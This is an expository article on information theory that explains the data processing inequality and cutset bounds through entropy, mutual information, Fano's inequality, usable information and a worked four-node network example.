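# Cutset bounds and the data processing inequality as limits on information flow between parts of a system

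## Background: measuring what one part of a system can learn about another

Information theory measures uncertainty, and how much of it an observation removes, in bits. Two of its results limit what one part of a system can learn about another when the parts exchange messages. The data processing inequality says that when information passes through a series of steps, no later step can add to what an earlier step delivered about the source. The cutset bound says that when a system is divided in two, one side can learn from the other at most what the links between them can carry. Both results apply whatever the parts are made of, because they depend only on the probabilities that connect one part's signals to another's.

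Cutset bounds and the data processing inequality both rest on definitions from the late 1940s. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and set aside its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A figure in bits therefore measures how many possibilities an observation rules out, regardless of how much those possibilities matter. Even the answer to the most important question about a system may provide only one bit.

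### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible values of X and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniformly random 20-bit record, which has about a million possible values, has an entropy of 20 bits. Entropy is lower when some values are more likely than others. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. Encoding the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 uses exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, while a fixed-length code uses 2.

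Entropy measures only what the receiver could not have worked out alone. Shannon pointed out that a machine computing the successive digits of π has zero entropy, because a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits without a channel between the two.

Now let someone observe a second quantity, Y. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for a person who knows Y. The mutual information is the difference,

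I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

or the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, works out a small case: a pair of binary digits that takes the values 10, 01 and 11 with equal probability. Each digit alone has an entropy of 0.918 bit and the pair has 1.585, so each digit gives about 0.25 bit about the other.

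That definition averages over all observations. Uncertainty cannot increase on average, but a particular observation can increase it. In Tulsiani's example, if the second digit is 0, the first must be 1. If the second digit is 1, the first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is a full bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.918 bit the observer started with.

How much Y reveals about X also depends on what the observer already knows. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Let X and Y be independent fair binary digits, and let Z be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Y alone gives 0 bits about X, but it gives 1 bit, the maximum possible, to someone who knows Z. Background knowledge can also reduce what Y reveals. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes,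 gives the simplest example, in which Z is a copy of Y. Someone who knows Z then learns nothing more from Y, so I(X;Y|Z) is 0.

The chain rule keeps the accounts straight when several pieces arrive:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁).

In words, the pair gives what the first piece gives alone, plus what the second adds once the first is known. In the example of the differing digits, Z and Y together give 0 + 1 = 1 bit about X, although neither gives any information about X alone. Two copies of X give 1 + 0 = 1 bit, not 2. The sum of what each piece gives separately can therefore be lower or higher than what they give together.

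Three quantities form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, when Z depends on X only through Y, so that X and Z are independent given Y. For example, let X be the 20-bit record, Y its first five digits, and Z a single digit that indicates whether those five contain an odd number of ones. Then Y gives 5 bits of information about X and Z gives 1, but Z adds nothing for someone who already knows Y. The data processing inequality is the general result that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) in every such chain.

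The notation X → Y → Z means that X and Z are independent given Y. The arrows don't specify what came first or what caused what; as Tulsiani notes, if X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then so is Z → Y → X. The condition is strict enough that the chain no longer holds if whoever computes Z has seen the record's sixth digit, since Z may then contain information about X that Y lacks.

### Noisy channels and the probability of error

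A noisy channel is a link whose input determines the probability of each possible output. The standard simple example is the binary symmetric channel, which carries one binary digit per use and flips it with probability δ.

A noisy channel loses information because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon imagined a source of 1,000 random binary digits per second and a channel that gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. The receiver's uncertainty amounts to 0.081 bits per digit, so the true rate is 919 bits per second, not the 990 found by subtracting the expected errors. To show why subtraction fails, he took the extreme case of a channel so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input. Half the digits would still be right by chance, so subtraction would give a rate of 500 bits per second, although the channel transmits no information.

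The capacity of a channel is the largest value of I(X;Y) over all probability distributions of the input X. An error-free link with 2ᵏ distinct symbols has a capacity of k bits per use. The binary symmetric channel reaches its capacity when 0 and 1 are sent equally often. That capacity is 1 − h(δ), where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1−δ) log₂(1−δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. At δ = 0.11, 89% of bits arrive correctly and the capacity is almost exactly 0.5 bit per use, half that of an error-free binary link.

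Shannon proved that reliable communication over a noisy channel is possible at any rate below capacity. Suitable codes make the frequency of errors as small as desired without the rate sinking towards zero, as it would if the sender simply repeated each digit more and more times. If the rate exceeds capacity, the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least the excess. The upper limit applies even to a system that runs only briefly, since n uses of such a channel can never convey more than n times its capacity. Reliable communication close to that limit, however, requires codes with long blocks of digits, so the theorem guarantees it only over many uses.

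To turn leftover uncertainty into a statement about mistakes, information theorists use Fano's inequality. Suppose X has N possible values, someone guesses it from Y, and the guess is wrong with probability p. Then

h(p) + p log₂(N − 1) ≥ H(X|Y).

The bound follows from counting the bits needed to correct the guess. Reporting whether the guess was wrong takes at most h(p) bits on average. In the fraction p of cases where it was wrong, identifying the right value among the other N − 1 takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits. Together with the guess, this information determines X, so the uncertainty about X that remains given the guess is at most h(p) + p log₂(N − 1) bits.

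Suppose a guesser has 10 bits of information about the 20-bit record. Ten bits of uncertainty remain, so Fano's inequality gives an error probability of at least 0.45. The actual probability may be much higher. A guesser who knows ten of the digits and nothing about the rest will be wrong 1,023 times in 1,024. A guesser who sees the whole record half the time, and nothing otherwise, also has 10 bits on average but is wrong only about half the time. Because Fano's inequality must hold for both guessers, it gives a lower bound on the error probability rather than an estimate of it.

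### A network of four nodes

Most systems of interest have more than one link. For example, a system might have four nodes, A, B, C and D. A holds a uniformly random 20-bit record, and the task is to get it to D, which starts with no information about it. The nodes work in rounds, and four links operate in each round.

| Link | Sent per round | Errors | Capacity per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 bit | none | 1 bit |
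| A → C | 3 bits | none | 3 bits |
| C → D | 2 bits | none | 2 bits |
| B → D | 1 bit | flips with probability 0.11 | about 0.5 bit |

B and C may store what they receive and process it in any way before sending anything on. The flips on the link from B to D are independent from round to round, and there are no other links. How many rounds must pass before D can have the record?

The record, everything that B and C receive between them, and the messages that D receives form a Markov chain in that order. The messages that C receives are not enough as the middle term, because D also receives messages from B.

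A cut divides the nodes into two groups, which Permuter and Shanin (2011), in *Multi-User Information Theory*, write as S and its complement. The cutset is the set of links that lead from one group to the other in the direction under consideration. For example, if A and B are in one group and C and D are in the other, the cutset consists of the links from A to C and from B to D. It excludes the links from A to B and from C to D because they stay within a group. Four cuts separate A from D, since B and C can each go in either group.

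A cutset depends on the direction of flow. Under the same division, the cutset from the side of C and D back to the side of A and B is empty, so nothing that originates at D can reach A. Adding a return link from D to A, even one that carried a million bits a round, would not help the record travel the other way. For networks of error-free links, *Noisy Network Coding* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2010) gives the limit as the sum of the capacities of only the links that start in S and end outside it. This sum, called the cutset capacity, also applies to noisy links if each runs from one node to one other and its noise is independent of the rest.

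### From pipes to information

The idea of a cutset comes from the study of flows. *Multiple User Information Theory* (El Gamal and Cover, 1980) describes a network of water pipes in which the flow across any cutset cannot exceed the total capacity of its pipes, so the smallest such total limits the flow through the whole network. *A note on the maximum flow through a network* (Elias, Feinstein and Shannon, 1956) proved that a flow equal to this limit always exists. According to the website Theorem of the Day, L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson independently published the same result that year.

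Unlike water, information is a "soft" quantity rather than a "hard" commodity, in El Gamal and Cover's terms. When a node sends a symbol, the signal received at the other end is random, and where transmissions interfere, it depends on what several nodes send at once. Such a network may have no separate pipes whose capacities can be added up.

For noisy networks, the cutset bound replaces the sum of capacities with a mutual information. In 1979, Cover and El Gamal showed that the smaller of two mutual informations limits the rate of the relay channel, a network with one sender, one receiver and one helper between them. El Gamal gave a bound for general noisy networks in 1981, and Cover and Thomas's textbook, *Elements of Information Theory*, made it standard. The general bound limits the rate across a cut to the conditional mutual information between what one side sends and what the other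 side receives, given what the receiving side sends.

Finding the exact capacity of such networks has proved much harder. In 1980, El Gamal and Cover thought a general theory was years away and might not be "mathematically nice". Thirty years later, Lim and colleagues still described complete answers as elusive. The cutset bound is valuable largely because it gives an upper limit even for networks whose exact capacity is unknown.

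The data processing inequality limits how much information can survive a given sequence of steps, while the cutset bound limits how much can cross a boundary whatever the parts on either side do with what they receive. Suppose a relay joins two noisy links, each of which flips binary digits with probability 0.11 and so has a capacity of about 0.5 bit per digit. If the relay passes on each digit as it arrives, the overall flip rate is about 0.196, and roughly 0.29 bit per digit survives. The data processing inequality guarantees only that this figure is no more than 0.5. If the relay may instead collect a long block, correct its errors and encode it again, the chain can carry close to 0.5 bit per digit, since El Gamal and Cover give the capacity of such a cascade as the smaller of the two link capacities.

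## The data processing inequality: why later steps cannot add information

A relay between two noisy links can store, correct and re-encode the digits it receives, but it cannot pass on more information about the source than it received. The proof needs only the chain rule for mutual information.

Suppose that X → Y → Z is a Markov chain. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of an information theory course at Duke University, expands the information that Y and Z together give about X in two ways, depending on which of them the observer learns first:

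I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

In a Markov chain, Z adds nothing for someone who already knows Y, so I(X;Z|Y) is 0. Setting the two expansions equal gives

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which is the data processing inequality.

The identity also gives the exact loss, I(X;Y|Z), which is the information about X that someone who knows only Z would gain by learning Y. In the earlier example of the 20-bit record, the first five digits give 5 bits and the single digit computed from them gives 1, so the loss is 4 bits.

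The reverse of a Markov chain is also a Markov chain, so the same argument shows that I(X;Z) ≤ I(Y;Z). The mutual information between X and Z is therefore no more than the mutual information across either step.

If the chain holds only approximately, I(X;Z|Y) is no longer 0, and the two expansions give a weaker bound:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The extra term measures the information about X that reaches Z without passing through Y. For example, if Z consists of the record's first five digits and a sixth digit obtained elsewhere, Z contains 5 + 1 = 6 bits of information about X.

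### When a step loses nothing

A processing step preserves all the information about X exactly when I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Every reversible step meets this condition because Z determines Y, and some irreversible steps meet it too.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times. Let X be the bias, Y the sequence of results and Z the number of heads. If there are seven heads, the 120 possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order gives no further information about it. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, which Tulsiani defines as a function of the data for which the inequality becomes an equality. If the coin is fair, the sequence has an entropy of 10 bits and the count about 2.7, so counting discards more than 7 bits about the tosses but none about the bias.

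Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question. The count would not be enough for someone who wanted to know how the first toss came out.

### Telling two distributions apart

A more general form of the inequality concerns two rival explanations of the same data. The relative entropy between distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The relative entropy D(P‖Q) measures how strongly, on average, data drawn from P favour P over Q. It is 0.53 bit per toss when P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin.

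If data from P and data from Q pass through the same channel, the relative entropy between the outputs is at most the relative entropy between the inputs. As *Information theory in Lean* (Luccioli, 2025) explains, processing cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a proof that again calculates one quantity in two ways, here the relative entropy of the input and output taken together. This quantity equals the relative entropy between the inputs, because the channel is the same in both cases, and it also equals the relative entropy between the outputs plus a remainder that cannot be negative. In the coin example, a link that flips each result with probability 0.11 reduces the relative entropy from 0.53 to 0.30 bit. Many noisy channels have a contraction coefficient below one, which guarantees a minimum loss.

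The inequality for mutual information follows from the one for relative entropy. I(X;Y) is the relative entropy between the distribution of Y given a value of X and the overall distribution of Y, averaged over the values of X. The step from Y to Z processes both distributions the same way, so no term in that average can grow.

Any yes-or-no test is also a processing step, so relative entropy limits how well it can distinguish two distributions. If a test based on one toss wrongly flags a fair coin as biased 1% of the time, the inequality implies that it can correctly flag the biased coin at most about 18% of the time. The best such test flags it only 1.8% of the time, so the limit is valid but very loose here.

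### From bits to decisions

The number of bits available does not determine how well someone can make a particular decision, which is often the question. One version of the inequality applies to decisions directly, without measuring information in bits.

Suppose Alice sees Y, while Bob sees only Z and has the best possible rule for guessing X from it. Alice can carry out the step from Y to Z herself, using her own random numbers if that step is noisy, and then apply Bob's rule. Because Z depends on X only through Y, her simulated Z has the same statistical relationship to X as Bob's real one, so her guesses are wrong as often as his. Alice may also have a better rule, so the lowest achievable error from Y is no higher than from Z.

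The argument works for any way of scoring mistakes, since Alice can reproduce the whole pattern of Bob's successes and failures. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove the result for an ideal classifier that sorts data into two classes in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*. Someone who sees the first five digits of the 20-bit record can guess the whole record correctly 1 time in 32,768, while someone who knows only whether those digits contain an odd number of ones succeeds 1 time in 524,288.

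The Markov chain guarantees Alice's advantage. Having more bits would not be enough. A person who knows the first ten digits of the record has 10 bits of information about it, and a person who knows only the last digit has 1 bit. Neither can simulate what the other sees, so the second person will still do better at guessing the last digit.

Alice's simulation also requires her to know how Z is produced from Y and to have enough time to produce it. Unlike an ideal observer, a real one may lack the knowledge or the time.

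### All contact through one interface

Suppose two components of a system interact only through a defined interface. Let A and B be their initial states, independent of each other, and let M be everything that passes between them. If messages go only from the first component to the second, anything the second later computes depends only on M and B. The result can contain at most I(A;M) bits of information about A, which is no more than the entropy of M. For example, if M is five binary digits, the second component can gain at most 5 bits of information about A, however it processes them.

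The same limit applies to a conversation in both directions. Suppose each message depends only on the sender's initial state and the messages so far, and count any private random choices as part of that state. The probability of a complete transcript M is then a factor that depends on A multiplied by a factor that depends on B. This makes A and B independent given M, so A → M → B is a Markov chain, and

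I(A;M,B) = I(A;M) + I(A;B|M) = I(A;M).

The second component, which has both M and B, therefore learns exactly as much about A as an outsider who reads the transcript. So two parties who start with no shared information cannot establish a secret by talking in public, unless they rely on limits to the eavesdropper's computing power.

For the bound to hold, M must include everything that crosses the interface. If a component can send its 5-bit message in any one of eight seconds, the choice of second can carry another 3 bits, for a total of 8.

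### Measuring a leaky boundary

Few real systems have an interface that accounts for every influence. In 2022, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a way to measure how far a system departs from that ideal. He wanted a definition of boundaries that would cover cell membranes and national borders as well as AI systems. One problem he had in mind was how to confine an AI system so that it affects the world only through approved output channels.

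Critch divides the complete state of the world at time t into four parts: the system's interior, Vₜ; the part of its boundary that carries its actions, Aₜ; the part that carries its perceptions, Pₜ; and the environment, Eₜ. He then defines two kinds of leakage for each step:

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁,Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ,Aₜ,Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁,Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ,Pₜ,Eₜ).

Infiltration is the information the environment adds about the system's next interior state and action when the current interior and boundary are already known. Exfiltration is the information the interior adds about the next perceptions and environment when the current environment and boundary are already known. If both are zero at every step, the interior and the environment influence each other only through the boundary.

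Infiltration is the same extra term that appears when a Markov chain holds only approximately. The information that the system's next state carries about the current environment is at most the information carried by its present interior and boundary, plus the infiltration. Suppose a controller reads one random bit per step from a sensor, while electrical interference copies a second, unrelated bit from outside straight into its memory. The infiltration is 1 bit per step, because the sensor's bit is already part of Pₜ and doesn't count.

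Critch also shows that infiltration must be zero if a decision rule that uses only the interior and the boundary gives the correct probabilities for the system's next interior state and action. The more infiltration there is, the less accurately any such rule can describe the system's behaviour.

Like any mutual information, these measures depend on the probabilities assumed. If the environment never varies, infiltration is zero even with no barrier, so a low value under calm conditions is no evidence that the boundary would withstand an attack. The measures also depend on how steps are combined, and Critch allows either an average or a maximum. A single breach of 1,000 bits in a million steps gives an average of 0.001 bits per step but a maximum of 1,000 bits.

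We also cannot tell from the number of bits whether a crossing was harmful. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their boundaries to exchange DNA. He does not regard this as a violation, because each cell opens according to its own decision rule.

### Keys, second paths and feedback

People can easily misapply the data processing inequality by assuming a Markov chain that does not exist. This can happen when the receiver already knows something relevant, as in the one-time pad, a simple encryption method.

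Let X be a secret binary digit and K a random key digit that the sender and receiver share, both equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of each other. The sender transmits M = X xor K, which is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they agree. As in the earlier example of the differing digits, I(X;M) = 0 but I(X;M|K) = 1 bit. Processing M alone therefore gives no information about X. The receiver also has K and computes the recovered digit from M and K together, so the correct chain is X → (M,K) → recovered digit. The data processing inequality then limits the information the recovered digit can carry about X to I(X;M,K), which is 1 bit.

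Suppose the sender transmits the ordinary sum X + K instead. Anyone can work out the secret from a sum of 0 or 2, but a sum of 1 reveals nothing about it without the key. An eavesdropper now learns half a bit on average, and the receiver still learns a full bit. Xie uses the same sum to show that two independent coin tosses can become dependent once their total is known.

A bound on how much a receiver can learn about X from a message M must be conditioned on the receiver's existing knowledge K, because I(X;M|K) can be far greater than I(X;M). The conditional information can never exceed the entropy of M, so a message of one binary digit delivers at most 1 bit even to a receiver with vast background knowledge. Limits based on the size of a message therefore hold whatever the receiver knows, but limits based on what the message reveals by itself may not.

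A second path can also break the assumed chain, as the link from B to D does in the four-node network. Someone monitoring only the link from C to D could underestimate how much information D has about the record by up to about 0.5 bit per round.

Feedback creates a different problem, because the supposed source may change in response to the result. If D tosses a coin and A then writes the outcome into the record, D has one digit of the record even though no link to D carried it.

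In *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*, Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013) discuss an extreme case in which each input to a channel is a copy of the previous output. The mutual information between inputs and outputs then equals the entropy of all the outputs except the last, regardless of how well the channel works. If the channel is broken and produces random bits whatever its input, the mutual information between the input and output sequences after 100 uses is 99 bits, even though the channel has conveyed no information.

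For such systems, information theorists use directed information, a measure introduced by James Massey:

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(Yᵢ; X₁,…,Xᵢ | Y₁,…,Yᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

Each term is the information that the inputs so far provide about the current output, given all the earlier outputs. For the broken channel, every term is zero. Derpich and colleagues cite a conservation law that divides mutual information into a forward and a backward part, which here are 0 and 99 bits. They also derive data processing inequalities for directed information within feedback loops, assuming only that no part of the loop responds to future signals.

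### Information that an observer can use

Processing often makes data more useful even though it adds no mutual information. Sorting a list of a million names adds no information about who is on it, but it cuts the number of comparisons needed to find a name from up to a million to about 20. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, which uses a public encryption key. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the text from the encrypted message, so the two have the same mutual information with whatever the text is about. But a reader with realistic computing power and without the private key can learn about it only from the unencrypted text.

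Such examples challenge the assumption that Alice has enough time to simulate what Bob sees. To take account of her limits, Xu and colleagues begin with a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Each rule f takes an observation y and assigns a probability f[y](x) to every possible value x of the unknown quantity. The family must also allow the observer to ignore the observation. With X as the unknown quantity and Y as the observation, the remaining uncertainty is

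H_V(X|Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[Y](X) over all rules f in V.

H_V(X) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

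Processing can increase usable information. Let Y be two random binary digits, and let X be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose the observer's rules can use only one of the digits. Y determines X completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the usable information is 0. If someone else compares the digits and passes on the result, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

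The gain is possible because the observer could not have made the comparison. Suppose instead that for every rule in V, V also contains the processing step followed by that rule. The observer can then make from Y any prediction it could make from Z, so processing cannot increase usable information. The data processing inequality therefore still holds for a limited observer that can do the processing itself.

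The original inequality also sets a floor that computation cannot break through:

H_V(X|Z) ≥ H(X|Z) ≥ H(X|Y).

An observer who has only Z, however it was computed from Y, remains on average at least as uncertain about X as an ideal observer who has Y. The ideal observer's uncertainty is therefore a floor. For an RSA message the floor is zero, and a sufficiently powerful computer could reach it. No computer can help with a one-time pad without the key, because the floor is the full entropy of the secret. Xu and colleagues accept the inequality as a limit on communication but object that it is less appropriate for machine learning. The floor is a safer basis for comparison than I_V, which can exceed mutual information when a limited observer's initial prediction is worse than necessary.

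Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be hard, so the primes provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to the internal representations of neural networks. A representation may determine the right answer but encode it in a form too complicated for a linear rule to use much of it.

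Sometimes the observer lacks knowledge rather than computing power. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that learns the centre of each of two classes from labelled examples and assigns new cases to the nearer centre. With enough examples, it becomes an ideal classifier, which no preprocessing can improve. But they prove that with any finite number, split equally between the classes, suitably reducing the number of measurements lowers its approximate error rate. If each case has 1,000 measurements, the centres are four standard deviations apart, and each class has ten examples, their formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions that preserve the difference between the classes lowers it to about 10%, compared with 2.3% for an ideal classifier. Choosing these dimensions takes knowledge that the original classifier lacked, which Turgeman and Tirer show can come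 from additional, unlabelled examples.

### Epiplexity and the value of computed data

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise a related puzzle about AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The program started with the rules, which take little space to write down, and ended with megabytes of learned strategy. They ask where that information came from, since AlphaZero was given no human games.

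Their answer separates what an observer can learn from a dataset from what remains unpredictable. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. They choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with that time limit can extract. The remaining cost of encoding the data is its time-bounded entropy.

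Both amounts can grow through computation alone. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from random bits. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. If one expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy, for an observer limited to fast computation, is close to a million bits. Its epiplexity remains small because the sequence contains almost no structure that such an observer could learn.

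The researchers used cellular automata, rows of binary cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule, to produce both structure and apparent randomness. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from a random starting row. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. The models made no progress on rule 30, which produced high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. On rule 54, they improved steadily throughout training, which indicated high epiplexity. The three rules are almost equally short, and each used the same amount of computation.

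Epiplexity is harder to measure than to define because nobody can search every possible program. A rough estimate adds up how far a neural network's prediction error exceeds its final level during training. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives estimates several times lower, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method readily provides a signal that takes little compute and can be used to train a network directly. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

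Epiplexity is a property of a dataset for a given observer, while the data processing inequality limits what one quantity reveals about another, so epiplexity can increase without violating the inequality. AlphaZero's strategies follow from the rules of chess, so an observer with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty about them, just as Shannon's second machine can compute the digits of π without a channel. But self-play could not reveal which opening a particular opponent has chosen for tomorrow's game. Synthetic training data and exchanges among language-model agents have the same limit. Computation can derive the consequences of information the system already has, but facts independent of that information must come from outside.

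## The cutset bound: how much can cross a partition

Facts from outside must cross a boundary, and the cutset bound limits how fast they can do so. Its general form applies to any number of nodes. In each time step, node i sends an input Xᵢ and receives an output Yᵢ. One channel connects all the nodes, and the combination of inputs determines the probability of each combination of outputs. The model therefore covers both separate cables and radio signals that interfere with one another. The channel is memoryless, so the outputs in a step depend on earlier events only through the inputs in that step.

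Before the first step, node i holds a message for node j that amounts to Rᵢⱼ bits per step. All the messages are uniformly random and independent. A set of rates is achievable if suitable codes make the probability of error as small as desired over enough steps. For any achievable rates, as Permuter and Shanin state the bound, there is some joint distribution of the inputs for which every cut satisfies

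Σ Rᵢⱼ ≤ I(X(S); Y(Sᶜ) | X(Sᶜ)),

where the sum runs over every node i in S and every node j in its complement, Sᶜ. Here X(S) stands for everything the nodes in S send in one step, and Y(Sᶜ) for everything the far side receives. The condition on X(Sᶜ) ensures that the far side's own transmissions do not count as news to it.

The bound must use the same distribution for every cut. Kramer and Savari, in *On Networks of Two-way Channels*, give an example where this matters. Three nodes form a triangle, and each pair shares a push-to-talk link, which carries 1 bit per step but only in one direction at a time. Node 1 wants to send the same message to nodes 2 and 3. Each cut alone allows 2 bits per step, because both links crossing it could carry data towards the receiving side. But the link between nodes 2 and 3 would have to point towards node 2 for one cut and towards node 3 for another. If it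 spends half its time in each direction, both of those cuts allow 1.5 bits per step, and any other split lowers the limit on one of them.

Node 1 can reach that rate by splitting the message into three equal parts. It sends parts one and two to node 2 and parts one and three to node 3. Nodes 2 and 3 then exchange parts two and three. If every link could carry a full bit in both directions at once, the limit would be 2.

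### Deriving the bound

The proof follows a single cut through n steps. Let W be all the messages that go from S to the far side, R their total rate, and V all the other messages. Since the messages are uniform and independent,

nR = H(W) = H(W|V).

This line would fail if the far side already had data related to W.

The far side must be able to work out W from its own messages and everything it receives, Yⁿ(Sᶜ). Fano's inequality therefore leaves little uncertainty about W:

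nR ≤ I(W; Yⁿ(Sᶜ) | V) + nεₙ,

where εₙ approaches zero as the probability of error does. For this step, Yⁿ(Sᶜ) has to include every signal that reaches the far side.

The chain rule, which holds for any random quantities, divides the information into one term for each step k:

I(W; Yⁿ(Sᶜ) | V) = Σ I(W; Yₖ(Sᶜ) | V, Yᵏ⁻¹(Sᶜ)),

where Yᵏ⁻¹(Sᶜ) is everything the far side received before step k. Each term is the far side's uncertainty about its next output before it learns W, minus its uncertainty afterwards.

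Each node chooses its input from its own messages and what it received in earlier steps, so the far side's current inputs, Xₖ(Sᶜ), are functions of V and Yᵏ⁻¹(Sᶜ). Conditioning on these inputs as well therefore leaves the uncertainty before unchanged. Dropping V and Yᵏ⁻¹(Sᶜ) from the conditioning cannot reduce the uncertainty, so the uncertainty before is at most H(Yₖ(Sᶜ) | Xₖ(Sᶜ)).

For the uncertainty afterwards, imagine an observer who also knows every current input and the entire history of the network. That observer is at least as certain about the next output. Because the channel is memoryless, only the current inputs matter, so the uncertainty is at least H(Yₖ(Sᶜ) | Xₖ(S), Xₖ(Sᶜ)). Subtracting gives a limit for each step:

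I(Xₖ(S); Yₖ(Sᶜ) | Xₖ(Sᶜ)).

The last stage averages these n limits. Let Q be a step chosen uniformly at random, and let X and Y be the inputs and outputs in that step. The average is I(X(S); Y(Sᶜ) | X(Sᶜ), Q). If the channel is the same in every step, Q affects the outputs only through the inputs, so removing Q from the condition cannot lower the value. Therefore R ≤ I(X(S); Y(Sᶜ) | X(Sᶜ)) + εₙ.

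As n grows, εₙ goes to zero. Fong and Yeung (2013), in *Cut-Set Bounds for Networks with Zero-Delay Nodes*, complete the argument by taking a limit of the averaged input distributions. Those distributions depend on the code but not on the cut, so one distribution satisfies the inequality for every cut.

### From mutual information to link capacities

In many systems, each link runs from one node to another and has its own independent noise. The far side's outputs then come from links that cross the cut or from its own internal links. Once the far side's inputs are known, the outputs of its internal links add no information about S, because only unrelated noise remains in them.

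For the links that cross, the entropy of all the outputs together is at most the sum of their separate entropies. The entropies of independent noises add up exactly. Together these facts give

I(X(S); Y(Sᶜ) | X(Sᶜ)) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢⱼ; Yᵢⱼ) ≤ Σ Cᵢⱼ,

where Xᵢⱼ and Yᵢⱼ are the input and output of the link from i to j, Cᵢⱼ is its capacity, and the sums cover the links in the cutset. The general bound has become the cutset capacity. There is also no longer any conflict between cuts, since every link has an input of its own. If each input independently follows the best distribution for its link, every cut reaches its full capacity at once.

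Error-free links allow a much shorter proof, which Permuter, Sabag and Kopetz (2012), in *Mathematical methods in communication*, build on the data processing inequality. Let M be the source's message, T everything that crosses the cutset in n steps, and M̂ the destination's reconstruction. The far side has nothing but T to work from, so M → T → M̂ is a Markov chain and

I(M; M̂) ≤ H(T) ≤ n Σ Cᵢⱼ.

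Fano's inequality then does the rest. The smallest cutset capacity, or min-cut, is an upper limit on the rate.

Kramer and Savari caution that the older argument about water pipes may not prove this bound when nodes code, because it relies on conservation, the rule that whatever flows into a junction flows out again. Permuter and colleagues describe two nodes that exchange one binary digit each through a relay. The relay sends both nodes the xor of the two digits it received, and each node recovers the other's digit by comparing the xor with its own digit. Two digits enter the relay, but only one distinct digit leaves it. The information-theoretic proof covers such schemes because it uses the number of possible contents of T, regardless of how the nodes produced them.

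### Solving the four-node network

In the network described earlier, A holds a uniformly random 20-bit record that D needs. Four cuts separate A from D:

| Nodes on A's side | Links in the cutset | Capacity per round |
|---|---|---|
| A | A → B, A → C | 1 + 3 = 4 bits |
| A, B | A → C, B → D | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 bits |
| A, C | A → B, C → D | 1 + 2 = 3 bits |
| A, B, C | B → D, C → D | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 bits |

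D can therefore receive at most 2.5 bits per round about the record. A faster link from A to B or C would not help, because neither link is in the smallest cutset. Increasing the capacity of the link from C to D from 2 bits to 3 would raise the limit to 3.5 bits. Increasing it further would not help, because the cut with A and B on one side allows only 3.5 bits.

After 4 rounds, D has at most 10 bits of information about the record, so its error probability is at least 0.45, as in the earlier example of Fano's inequality. To reach 1% error, D can have at most about 0.28 bit of uncertainty left, so it needs at least 19.72 bits of information. Seven rounds supply at most 17.5 bits, which leaves an error probability of at least 0.10, so D needs at least 8 rounds.

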